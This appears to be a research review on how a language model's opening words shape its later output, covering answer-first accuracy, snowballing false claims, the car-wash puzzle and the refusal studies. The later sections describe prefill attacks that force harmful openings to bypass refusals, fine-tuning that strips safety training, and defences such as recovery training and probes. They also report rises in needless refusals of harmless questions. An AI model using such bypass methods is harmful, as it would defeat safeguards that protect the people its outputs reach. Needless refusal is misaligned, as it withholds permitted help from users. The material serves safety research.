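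Sin and colleagues also asked three of the models for a summary or a statement of confidence instead, to check whether any extra task would have the same effect. The table gives average accuracy in percent, and its first row shows the same models when they only had to answer.

| Requested after the answer | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.7 | 41.6 | 20.8 |
| A summary | 32.6 | 43.5 | 20.2 |
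| A statement of confidence | 34.5 | 44.4 | 21.1 |
| A justification | 35.9 | 45.3 | 21.8 |

The justification did best on all three sets, so expecting a longer reply doesn't fully explain the effect. The differences are small, though, and most of the gain on MMLU-Pro comes from one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The ranking fits the idea that the network prepares its explanation, but also the idea that the instruction prompts more careful text.

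A training experiment offers some further support for preparation. Sin and colleagues trained ten models on about 3,500 mathematics problems, adjusting the weights only to improve the justifications, not the answers that came before them. The opening answers still became more accurate, and in 91% of settings they were more accurate than the original models' answers under the answer-only instruction. Learning to justify seems to improve something that the model also uses to answer. However, training on 3,500 worked solutions could also make a model better at mathematics, which would improve its answers without any preparation. A more direct test would be to look for the steps of the justification in the activations at the answer's position.

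### What a drop in accuracy shows

Qwen's fall from 91.8% to 29.4% shows that its opening answers were worse, which is what one would expect if the model had no chance to work out the answer first. The fall is not evidence of lock-in through text, where the model states a wrong number and is then stuck with it, because the grade depended only on the opening number. The score would have been the same whether the explanation that followed defended that number, corrected it or ignored it.

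Results for models that write only an answer support this reading. In Sin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.5-27B scored 46.7% on GSM8K when it gave only an answer, 47.7% when it added a justification afterward, and 97.4% when it could think before answering. The answer-only condition had no later text for the answer to influence, yet accuracy was as low as with a justification. GPT-4o's 17% with Fan's answer-only form and the judge's score of 3.13 without reasons fit the same pattern. Lost working space is enough to explain all of these results, although commitment to the stated answer could also be present.

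To separate the two, an experimenter can ask for the answer twice, once at the start and once after the explanation. Let R be the accuracy when reasoning comes first, A₁ the accuracy of the opening answer and A₂ the accuracy of the answer after the explanation. Then

R − A₁ = (R − A₂) + (A₂ − A₁)

A₂ − A₁ measures how much the model recovers by writing out its reasoning, and R − A₂ measures how much it still loses because it stated an answer first. For Qwen on ReasonOrderQA, R is 91.8 and A₁ is 29.4, but the published scores don't determine A₂. If A₂ were 90, the model would have corrected nearly all its wrong first answers and there would be almost no lock-in, whereas if A₂ were 35, it would have kept most of them.

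Even this control has a weakness, because a model may write a shorter or less careful explanation when it has already given an answer. That would lower A₂ even if the model would readily switch to a different answer. The drop would still be an effect of the opening words, but asking for a full derivation might be enough to fix it. Researchers could check for this by having the model begin with a neutral sentence of the same length instead of an answer, and then write the same kind of explanation.

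Sampling a model several times on the same question and comparing runs that open with different answers would also isolate the effect of the opening. But Yu and colleagues ran Qwen and LLaDA at temperature 0, and Sin and colleagues ran all their models at that setting, so each model produced only one opening per question.

### When the model thinks first

Sin and colleagues also gave their two instructions to models with thinking turned on. The table shows percentage accuracy on AMC 8, a mathematics competition for school pupils. In every column, the visible reply opens with the answer.

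| Model | Answer only | Answer, then justification | Thinking, then answer only | Thinking, then answer and justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27.8 | 30.7 | 92.2 | 90.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.1 | 37.3 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.0 | 47.4 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 31.7 | 32.8 | 87.0 | 89.6 |

Thinking raised accuracy by 31 to 64 points, even though the reply still began with the answer. So an answer-first reply is not a problem in itself if the model can think beforehand. Sin and colleagues did not test a condition where the model thinks and then gives its visible reasoning before its answer, so these results don't show whether putting the answer first still lowers accuracy slightly.

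Fan's results also suggest that the format of the reply matters less when the model thinks first. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 5.3 points lower on competition problems when it had to fill in an elaborate form than when it reasoned in free text. With extended thinking, the gap was 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. This was an exploratory test on 133 problems.

When a model thinks before replying, the explanation after its verdict may accurately describe that thinking or may be a new argument for the same conclusion. Any lock-in that affects the verdict would have to happen during the thinking, where an early guess could shape later steps.

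A model can also skip thinking even when thinking is turned on, which is easy to miss. When Qwen3-8B was told to state its answer immediately, with thinking turned on, it left its thinking block empty on 78% of AMC 8 problems and scored only 23.5%. When the instruction also asked for a justification, it scored 91.8%. Most of that difference probably comes from whether the model thought at all.

The same problem may affect the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini. With thinking set to low, asking them for a justification raised accuracy in all 27 settings, by 4.3 points on average. The request may have helped them prepare a better answer, or it may just have made them think longer before answering. Comparing the length of their thinking under the two instructions would help show which.

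## Wrong first answers and the explanations that follow

Swapping the order of answer and reasoning shows how good an opening answer is, but not whether a wrong one spoils the text after it. To find that out, someone has to check the explanation too. Zhang and colleagues did so in 2023 with ChatGPT and GPT-4, in versions that are now long out of date. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, and within each set every question had the same correct answer:

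- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (yes)
- whether a given US state ever had a senator who went to a given college (no)
- whether a traveller can get from one city to another using a list of 12 one-way flights (no)

A wrong verdict on any of these questions needs a specific false claim to support it, for example about a factor, a name or a flight. GPT-4 gave its verdict in the first token 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.40%. On average, GPT-4 was wrong 83% of the time and ChatGPT 60%, and both models justified every wrong verdict.

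Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 said it wasn't and supported this with the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 said no. They call this hallucination snowballing: a model makes a mistake and then supports it with false claims that it rejects when asked about them separately.

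By this test, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false supporting claims and ChatGPT 67%. ChatGPT recognised 97% of its false flight routes but only 37% of its false factorisations. Many of its wrong factors may therefore just reflect poor arithmetic.

One weakness of the test is that all the numbers were prime, so the correct answer to every checking question about a factor was "No". A model that tends to answer "No" to divisibility questions would seem to recognise its mistakes without working anything out. Asking about true factors of other numbers would have controlled for this. The problem affects the flight questions less, because GPT-4 usually began its answers to those with "Yes" and then rejected 94% of its false routes when asked about them separately.

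### What step-by-step prompting cured

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions cut the average error rate from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. With this prompt, neither model got any senator questions wrong.

The remaining mistakes still snowballed. GPT-4 made 58 mistakes in 1,500 questions, and it supported 55 of them with a claim it could identify as false. In one answer about flights, ChatGPT wrote that three flights leave city E, when only two do, and then listed a third that doesn't exist. The miscount came in the middle of the reasoning, so this can happen even when a model doesn't state its verdict first.

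In the 2024 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues added an open model, Llama-2-70B. The same prompt raised its error rate on prime numbers from 50% to 73%. They also combined three questions into one, for example asking which of three states had ever had a senator from Princeton. Even with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT) and GPT-4 got more than half of these wrong, and the researchers found that they again committed to answers early.

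Llama-2 also allowed a test of beam search. Keeping ten candidate texts lowered the error rate on questions about primes from 50% to 35% but raised it on questions about senators from 53% to 73%, and the average error rate didn't change.

### Do false claims multiply in larger models?

A wrong verdict is one kind of early mistake, but in long factual answers, such as biographies, any false claim could lead to others. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this in open models of different sizes with their thinking modes turned off. Claude, with access to web search, split each response into individual claims and labelled each one supported or unsupported. The table shows how often the next claim was unsupported in Qwen3 models.

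| Model | After a supported claim | After an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Larger models make fewer false claims after a true one, but a false claim raises the chance of another by a larger factor. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball faster. In the three larger models, though, from 1.7 billion parameters upward, a false claim raises the chance of another by about the same amount, roughly 20 percentage points. The ratio rises across these models because the rate of false claims after a true one falls.

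The paper's title also needs to be interpreted carefully. On one set of open-ended questions, Qwen3-32B's rate of unsupported claims rose from 11% at the start of a response to roughly 28% at the end, while the smallest model's rose from 63% to roughly 72%. The large model's rate more than doubled and the smallest model's grew by only 14%, but the large model was still far more accurate at the end.

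False claims may also cluster because some subjects are obscure. Chakrabarti partly controlled for this by using only responses that contained both true and false claims. Without that restriction, the ratios run from 1.28 to 2.85, so much of the raw effect came from differences between topics. Obscurity could also explain some of the remaining effect, since some parts of a biography can be more obscure than others.

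To explain the effect, Chakrabarti compares each model with a stronger one, token by token. For a candidate token x, let

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the probability the model gives to x and p_O is the probability the stronger model gives it. Averaging over the tokens that the weaker model might write gives

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

Chakrabarti calls the first term squared bias and the second term risk. Bias is the average disagreement between the models, and risk is how much the disagreement varies from one candidate to another.

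Suppose a weaker model is about to write someone's year of birth and gives 1904 and 1906 a probability of 0.5 each, while the stronger model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then δ is −0.59 for 1904 and 1.61 for 1906. The squared bias is 0.26 and the risk is 1.21, so risk makes up 82% of the total. If the stronger model had also given each year a probability of 0.5, both terms would be zero even though the weaker model's probabilities were the same, so a model's risk can't be determined from its own uncertainty.

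Risk's share of the total rose from 31% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 49% in the 14-billion one. Chakrabarti also found that a model's own uncertainty jumps when a false claim begins and falls halfway back in less than one token, while risk takes three to five tokens to do the same. The model then looks confident while the stronger model still disagrees with it. This makes such errors hard to detect, but it may not explain why the next claim is false. In one part of the study, responses of about 256 tokens contained around eight claims, or about one every 30 tokens, so most of the extra risk would be gone by the next claim unless the two were close together.

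The ratios in the table don't depend on the choice of stronger model, because they come from the web-checked labels, which depend on Claude's accuracy as a checker. The split into bias and risk depends entirely on that choice, since both terms measure distance from the stronger model, which makes mistakes of its own. Chakrabarti mostly used a larger Qwen3 model. With DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model from a different company, uncertainty again fell back faster than the disagreement did, but bias and risk now faded at about the same speed. Swapping the stronger model tested only the pattern after a false claim. The rise from 31% to 49% comes from comparisons with Qwen3-32B.

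Chakrabarti also tried to reduce the risk directly by adjusting the weaker model's probabilities at points where the stronger model favoured a token that the weaker one underrated. The adjustment shrank the variance of δ while keeping its average fixed, and it removed 35% to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the response across six models. Those figures are for the best of several settings, chosen after the results were in. The method also requires running the stronger model alongside the weaker one. Increasing the variance gave no such benefit in the Qwen and OLMo models, which supports the idea that variance matters.

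A narrower version of the adjustment, applied only between two consecutive false claims, prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. This is weaker evidence for the adjustment than the percentages suggest, because the cases were selected for having two false claims, and drawing the second claim again would often have produced a true one without any adjustment. In the table, half of Qwen3-8B's claims after a false one are true without the adjustment, while the adjustment prevented only 33% to 39% of its second false claims. The result does show that one false claim doesn't force another, since the first was still in the text.

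### The car-wash question

Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They have to drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces this question to a post on the social network Mastodon, whose author had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four recommended walking. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (2026) found that 42 of the 53 also recommended walking when asked once.

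Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, has used the question to study early commitment. In the first experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered correctly without a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the question). It answered correctly in 85% of runs when the system prompt told it to work through a template called STAR (situation, task, action, result). In March 2026, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the same short prompt, answered correctly in all 20 runs, and then in all of another 100. Jo then tested the template inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from a job-interview coaching app. Accuracy fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another, in 20 runs each. The model's thinking mode was off throughout.

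Jo's explanation is that the long prompt made the model state its conclusion before it used the template. This is possible, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate, gave it a detailed background and suggested answers of 30 to 60 words. The line "Lead with specifics, not generalities" is the closest the printed prompt comes to asking for a conclusion first. With the profile that scored 0%, none of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so it seems more likely that the model never did the necessary reasoning than that it did so too late.

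Jo's main example is a response from a separate manual test. It opens with "Short answer: Walk", goes through the template, notes that the car has to get there, and ends by telling the user to drive. Jo takes this to show that the model committed to the wrong answer before it reasoned. The opening was wrong, and a hurried reader might stop there, but the response is evidence against lock-in through text because the model reversed its first answer within a few lines.

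### Wrong even after thinking

In July, Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, put the question to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, under five system prompts, with thinking on and off. Each combination had 20 sampled runs and one run with greedy decoding. The model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of the sampled runs for each combination and in every greedy run, even with the prompt that included the fact that the car was parked in the user's driveway. Only 10 of the 210 responses recommended driving, 9 of them with thinking on. Jo scored the first recommendation in each visible reply, so a reply that later corrected itself would still have counted as wrong.

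Thinking seemed to help a good deal in an earlier run, but nearly all of that benefit disappeared when the limit on each response went from 1,024 tokens to 4,096. In the earlier run, the rate of wrong answers with thinking on was between 45% and 95%, depending on the prompt. However, 35 of the thinking runs had no answer for Jo to score, and 31 of those had hit the limit in the middle of thinking. No response hit the 4,096-token limit.

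Jo also looked for signs of the answer in the model's activations, using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For 22 of the responses, Jo gave the oracle activations from just before the answer appeared and asked whether the model was going to say walk or drive.

| Source of the activations | Oracle's answer was "walk" |
|---|---|
| Responses that went on to recommend walking | 10 of 16 |
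| Responses that went on to recommend driving | 5 of 6 |
| Unrelated text, such as recipes and code | 4 of 23 |

Jo reads this as preliminary evidence that "walk" is the model's default state, which long reasoning occasionally overrides at the last moment. The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that the oracle was responding to the topic, since the responses were about a short trip on foot and the unrelated texts were not. The oracle gave "walk" at least as often for responses that ended in "drive" as for those that ended in "walk", so its answer didn't predict what the model would say. Jo found that the oracle favoured "walk" even where both words appeared close by, which makes it unlikely that it was just repeating nearby words but doesn't rule out the simpler explanation.

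The method was also sensitive to the question's wording. When Jo included the answer itself in the activations and asked what the model would answer, the oracle got only 2 of 16 right. Naming the two options in the question raised this to 11. Jo tested only one layer of one model, and the oracle's tendency to read "walk" did not increase significantly from the start of the response to the answer.

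Jo's studies also disagree about the template. The short prompt was identical in all of them.

| Model | Setting | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Short prompt | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Short prompt | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Template inside the long prompt | 0% or 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | Short prompt, thinking off | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Short prompt, thinking on | 0% |

In March, Jo argued that the template works because it puts reasoning before the conclusion. In July, Jo suggested that it commits the model to a wrong answer by making it fill in an "Action" line early. These explanations can't both hold in general, because "Situation" and "Task" come before "Action" in every case. The difference more likely lies in whether the model notes on those first lines that the car has to be at the car wash. If it does, the right action follows, but if it describes the task as a choice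 between two ways of making a short trip, it goes on to recommend walking.

### How newer models do

The question is now famous enough that developers may have trained on it, so new questions of the same kind are a better test. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 everyday scenarios with an unstated requirement, then made a second version of each with a small edit that removes the requirement. For instance, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk. The researchers tested ten models as they were in July 2026.

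Most models did well overall, but scenarios like the car wash, where something has to be physically present, were the hardest. The average score on them was 73%, compared with at least 92% on every other kind. GPT-5.4 was right in 47% of its samples and Llama 4 Scout in 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 made essentially no mistakes. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

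A correct "drive" doesn't always mean the model noticed the requirement. When the edit removed the requirement, Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the more cautious action 18% of the time, compared with about 10% for human raters. Opper later recorded one answer each from two newer models on the original question. GPT-5.5 chose walking and Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving. Single answers are weak evidence, and models released since then may do better.

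### One mistake or two?

In the 9677 example, GPT-4 wrote "No" and then a false factorisation. Perhaps writing "No" led it to invent a factor. Or perhaps its activations already represented 9677 as composite, and this produced both the "No" and the factor. If the second explanation is right, the response would have gone wrong even without the "No".

The separate checking question can't settle this, because the new session both removes the "No" and changes the question. It does count against the possibility that the model believed 13 divides 9677. But a model could treat 9677 as composite without having identified a factor, just as a person might feel sure that a number isn't prime and then guess a divisor.

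Suppose a model is asked whether each of 100 primes is prime, and for 75 of them it opens with "No" and gives a false factor. These responses could result from the opening word or from an earlier belief that the numbers weren't prime. Making the 75 responses open with "Yes" would help separate the two explanations. Most of the false factors should disappear if the word caused them, whereas a model with an earlier belief should often retract or contradict the "Yes". Chakrabarti's pairs of false claims are similarly ambiguous, since one gap in a model's knowledge could produce both claims.

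For the car wash question, there is some evidence that models favor the wrong answer before they write the first word. Li, Zhang and colleagues took seven open models, added the cue "Final:" right after the question, and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. Six of the seven gave "walk" the higher probability for every phrasing of the question. Their average ratios ranged from about 9 to 1 to about a million to one, so the wrong answer was rarely an unlikely word picked by chance.

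They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The preference for walking weakened with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking a short distance makes sense. The need to bring the car lowered the preference by a roughly constant amount, but at short distances this wasn't enough to change the answer. The six models didn't switch to driving until the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

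*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) also attributes the wrong answers to the stated distance, citing replies from Gemini and DeepSeek that recommend walking and then list reasons. A model that gives too much weight to distance would write such reasons whether or not it had already written "walk". Qwen3-8B's failures with thinking on are also evidence that the first word of the reply wasn't the cause, because that word came after the thinking. An early sentence in the thinking could still have fixed the conclusion.

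The words themselves could still have an additional effect. A model might start with a preference for walking, write "walk", and then be even less likely to notice the problem with the car. Comparing sampled runs with different openings would measure that effect, but Zhang and colleagues took only one response per question, even at higher temperatures. When a model prefers "walk" by a million to one, sampling will almost never produce the other opening, so the experimenter has to write it.

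## Forced openings and the decision to refuse

Most experiments that supply a model's opening words study refusal. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal usually shows in the first few words, so researchers can prefill a compliant opening and see what follows. If the opening words determine whether the model complies, it should continue with the harmful request. If a judgement about the request controls the response, the model should break off and refuse.

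### A change in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with the base models behind them. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no safety training. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two versions' next-token probabilities are:

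D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the safety-trained model's probability for token x, Q(x) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is 0 when the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose that after a harmful request the trained model gives a refusing word a probability of 0.98 and a complying word 0.02, while the base model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is then 1.09, using natural logarithms. If at a later token the trained model's probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45 and the base model's are 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is only 0.005.

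Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from another model. They measured how far a safety-trained model's predictions diverged from its base model's at each token of those answers. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Safety training had mainly changed how responses begin, a pattern Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment.

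The chain rule shows why this can look like full protection. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor, the probability of the first token, h₁. The second factor, the probability of the remaining tokens given h₁, may stay as high as in the base model, and it alone matters once someone has supplied h₁. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful answers when it wrote its own opening. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully in 42% of cases. When they supplied 40 tokens, it did so in 57%.

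Forced openings also work in the other direction. Without one, the Llama and Gemma base models gave harmful answers to 69% and 85% of the requests. When the response began with a stock refusal, those rates fell to between 1% and 16%, depending on the wording. This is strong evidence for lock-in through text. An earlier decision to refuse can't explain the drop, because the same models mostly complied when they generated their own openings. They had learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining usually go on declining.

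Further training can undo the protection just as easily. A few training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88%, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. A full training run raised the rate to 89%, but only to 4.6% when Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones.

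### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues point to the training data. People who write example responses don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model writes, so a model that nearly always opens with a refusal is rarely penalized for a harmful opening.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how models learn. The training loss for a token with probability p is −log p, and training raises the token's score in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.95 for a token with a probability of 0.05, but 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict much of the rest, so training on the later tokens changes it little. Lyu and colleagues prove that the training signal at late positions is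 close to zero if the base model is nearly certain of every token there.

Real models are less certain of the next token than the theorem requires. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers. But Lyu and colleagues count a probability of around 0.5 as high in open-ended text, and at 0.5 the signal is still half its maximum. Their account therefore explains why the signal would be weaker at late positions, but not why it would be absent.

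*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) puts more weight on position itself. It argues that early tokens receive stronger signals because they have shorter chains of dependence in the loss. Teaching a model to start refusing late in a response should be hard if position is the main obstacle, but easy if predictability is, because a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer is very surprising.

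### Training on recoveries

Training a model to refuse after a harmful opening turned out to be fairly easy. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. Half of the responses to these requests were ordinary refusals, and the other half began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching abruptly to a refusal. They also included harmless requests, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep its other behaviour the same. The table shows how often the model continued harmfully after a forced opening.

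| Tokens of a harmful answer supplied | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training also reduced the success of two other kinds of attack that don't supply an opening. In a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model now diverged much more from the base model at later tokens too. A small amount of training on recoveries removed most of the effect of a forced opening, so autoregressive generation doesn't force a model to continue what it has begun.

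All the openings in the table are within the range of lengths the model saw in training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer openings, up to 2,500 tokens, and checked whether a refusal appeared in the next 50 tokens. After a 500-token harmful opening, a Gemma-2-9B model with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. The same model without that training refused at most 1.3% of the time. Recovery training clearly helped beyond the lengths it covered, but just 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions cut the refusal rate at 100 tokens from 90% to 10%.

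Two later methods make the training conditions harsher. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, combine forced openings with damage to the model's activations. They compute a refusal direction r by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. During training, they remove this direction at randomly chosen layers and positions, replacing the activations h with

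h − r(r · h)

where r has length 1. The model then has to learn to refuse without the signal it normally uses. Across four families of models and six kinds of attack, this cut the attacks' success rates by about 95%.

Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text can turn a response harmful even after a long refusal, so they train models to recover from such text at any point in a response. Opening with a refusal therefore doesn't determine how a response ends either, because what the model has just written can outweigh how it began.

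### Writing the decision down first

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the opening's influence instead of trying to reduce it. Their models first write a short assessment of what the user wants, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. In the simplest version, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its decision in the last turn is to refuse in a conversation known to be harmful, or to comply in one known to be harmless. The reward also depends on whether there is a reply, but not on what the reply contains.

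On conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns, training the decision alone raised the share of safe replies from 60% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46% to 93% for Qwen3-8B. Even before training, a model forced to write "refuse" as its decision always gave a safe reply. This is deliberate lock-in through text, though the models were also following an instruction to base the reply on the decision.

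A binding decision makes the reply consistent, but the decision can still be wrong. Making it binding also led to many more needless refusals. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 10% to 20% for Llama and from 7% to 26% for Qwen.

### A harm signal that outlasts the opening

In Zhang and colleagues' tests of models without recovery training, a forced opening of 25 tokens cut several models' refusal rates on one standard set of harmful requests from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% at 100 tokens and between 0% and 15% with longer openings. The tests identified refusals by typical phrases, so they would have missed cases where a model drifted into harmless text without formally refusing.

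Such tests are possible only where users can write the start of a reply. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can do this, and *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found every such model it tested vulnerable to these attacks. Whether users of a hosted model can do it depends on the provider. Anthropic's interface allowed it when Qi and colleagues wrote in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues used it with Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025.

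Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the models could still recognise the harm in what they were writing. Chat models read a conversation with special markers that show whose turn is starting. The researchers inserted the marker for the model's own turn into the middle of the harmful response. After 500 tokens of harmful text, Gemma-2-9B refused between 79% and 94% of the time, up from almost never. A similar method returned Claude Sonnet 4 to refusal rates of at least 90%. The harmful text hadn't made refusal impossible, and the models resumed refusing once they reached a position where refusals normally begin.

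Probes trained on the activations at the inserted marker distinguished harmful from harmless responses with more than 99.5% accuracy in most of the models tested, and they still worked at 2,500 tokens. They worked even in a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse after the marker. On Gemma-2-9B, a probe flagged nearly every harmful response but only 0.4% of the XSTest questions.

The probe separated harmful from harmless cases poorly right after the request, and it improved as the response grew longer. It was therefore not detecting an early judgement that had survived the forced opening. As the harmful text grew, the network had more evidence of harm to read. These results don't support the broader conclusion that a forced opening changes a model's words but not its judgement.

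The signal was also much weaker at the last ordinary token of the response, where the network computes the next word. In one example from Gemma-2, features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout the harmful text and became active at the inserted marker. So the model could still recognise harm, but it made little use of that ability in ordinary generation and wasn't visibly suppressing a refusal as it wrote.

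### Do reasoning models decide before they think?

A reasoning model can consider a request at length before replying, so a refusal doesn't have to depend on the reply's first words. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested how much the thinking contributes in four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The main tests used 2,500 harmful requests, most of them disguised, and 2,885 harmless ones, many of which look suspicious. Four classifiers voted on whether each final reply was a refusal.

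A probe on the activations at the first token of the thinking predicted whether the model would ultimately refuse or comply, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant replies, was 76% to 88%. Both ranges come from testing harmful and harmless requests separately, so the probe wasn't just telling the two sets apart. The first word of the thinking predicted almost nothing by itself. Probes on the activations during the request predicted the outcome only weakly through most of its length, and the prediction improved sharply near the end.

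This is good evidence that the activations contain information about the outcome before the thinking starts, but it doesn't show that each response is already decided. All runs on a request start from the same activations, so a probe at the first token can estimate how often the request leads to a refusal, but not which runs will end in one. The probe may also partly detect the type of request, since models refuse some types more often than others. A classifier that reads only the words of the request would be a stronger comparison than one that reads the first word of the thinking.

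Ri and colleagues also tracked how well the activations separate the two outcomes over the course of the thinking. Their measure is

J(t) = ‖μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)‖² / V(t)

where μ_R(t) and μ_C(t) are the average activations at point t for runs that end in refusal and compliance, and V(t) is the variance within the two groups. J was high at the start, dropped in the middle and rose again at the end, in these four models and five others. The dip doesn't necessarily mean that the models became undecided. In the middle of the thinking, different runs discuss different things, which increases V(t) and lowers J even if the decision hasn't changed.

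### How much the thinking changes

To find out when outcomes settle, Ri and colleagues sampled eight blocks of thinking for each request and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From every cut they drew eight final replies. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, then

4q(1 − q)

is 0 when all the replies agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut in every model, and it fell further at later cuts. Coin tosses would give 0.875. For comparison, a value of 0.19 corresponds to replies that go the same way 95% of the time.

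Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first 20% of the thinking. Their measure only partly supports this, because it compares replies generated from the same cutoff point in the thinking with each other, not with replies from later cutoffs. A model that always refused at 20% and always complied at 100% would score 0 at both points, even though its decision had changed. In a separate test, longer thinking made most of the models more willing to comply, so the later thinking has some effect.

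For every request, they also compared 32 replies written with thinking switched on to 32 written with it off. Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same majority outcome in both settings, depending on the model and the set of requests. Thinking didn't make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With it on, three models complied more often with both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

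The thinking often looks like deliberation, shifting from sentences that lean towards refusal to ones that lean towards compliance, or the reverse. Ri and colleagues had three other language models label the stance of every sentence in the thinking for 500 requests. The stance changed at least once in between 15% and 34% of the blocks of thinking. For each change, the researchers sampled 100 final replies from the point just before it and 100 from the point just after.

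About 74% of the changes came when the outcome was already settled, meaning at least 95% of the replies from just before the change went the same way. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the replies. Nearly all the changes that did have a significant effect moved the replies in the direction the text suggested.

Most of the visible deliberation therefore did not affect the outcome. But an outcome that is settled halfway through the thinking may have been settled by earlier sentences in the thinking rather than at the start. In that case, the thinking did affect the outcome, even though the later change of stance did not.

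### Should clear requests be settled at once?

A model doesn't need several paragraphs to recognise an openly harmful request, so it would be odd if its decision stayed uncertain for long. Recognising harm usually doesn't require step-by-step computation, unlike following a ball under shuffled cups. Ri and colleagues accept that some requests are clear enough to decide immediately, and they don't treat early predictability as a fault in itself.

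However, the researchers' requests were mostly not of this kind. They chose harder sets because the stronger models already refused nearly all the harmful requests in the easier ones. The models made many mistakes on the harder sets, as the table shows. Its last two columns show the results when the researchers added a five-word safety reminder at the start of the models' thinking.

| Model | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Complied, with reminder | Refused harmless, with reminder |
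|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 68.2% | 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 30.7% | 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | 31.9% | 71.9% |
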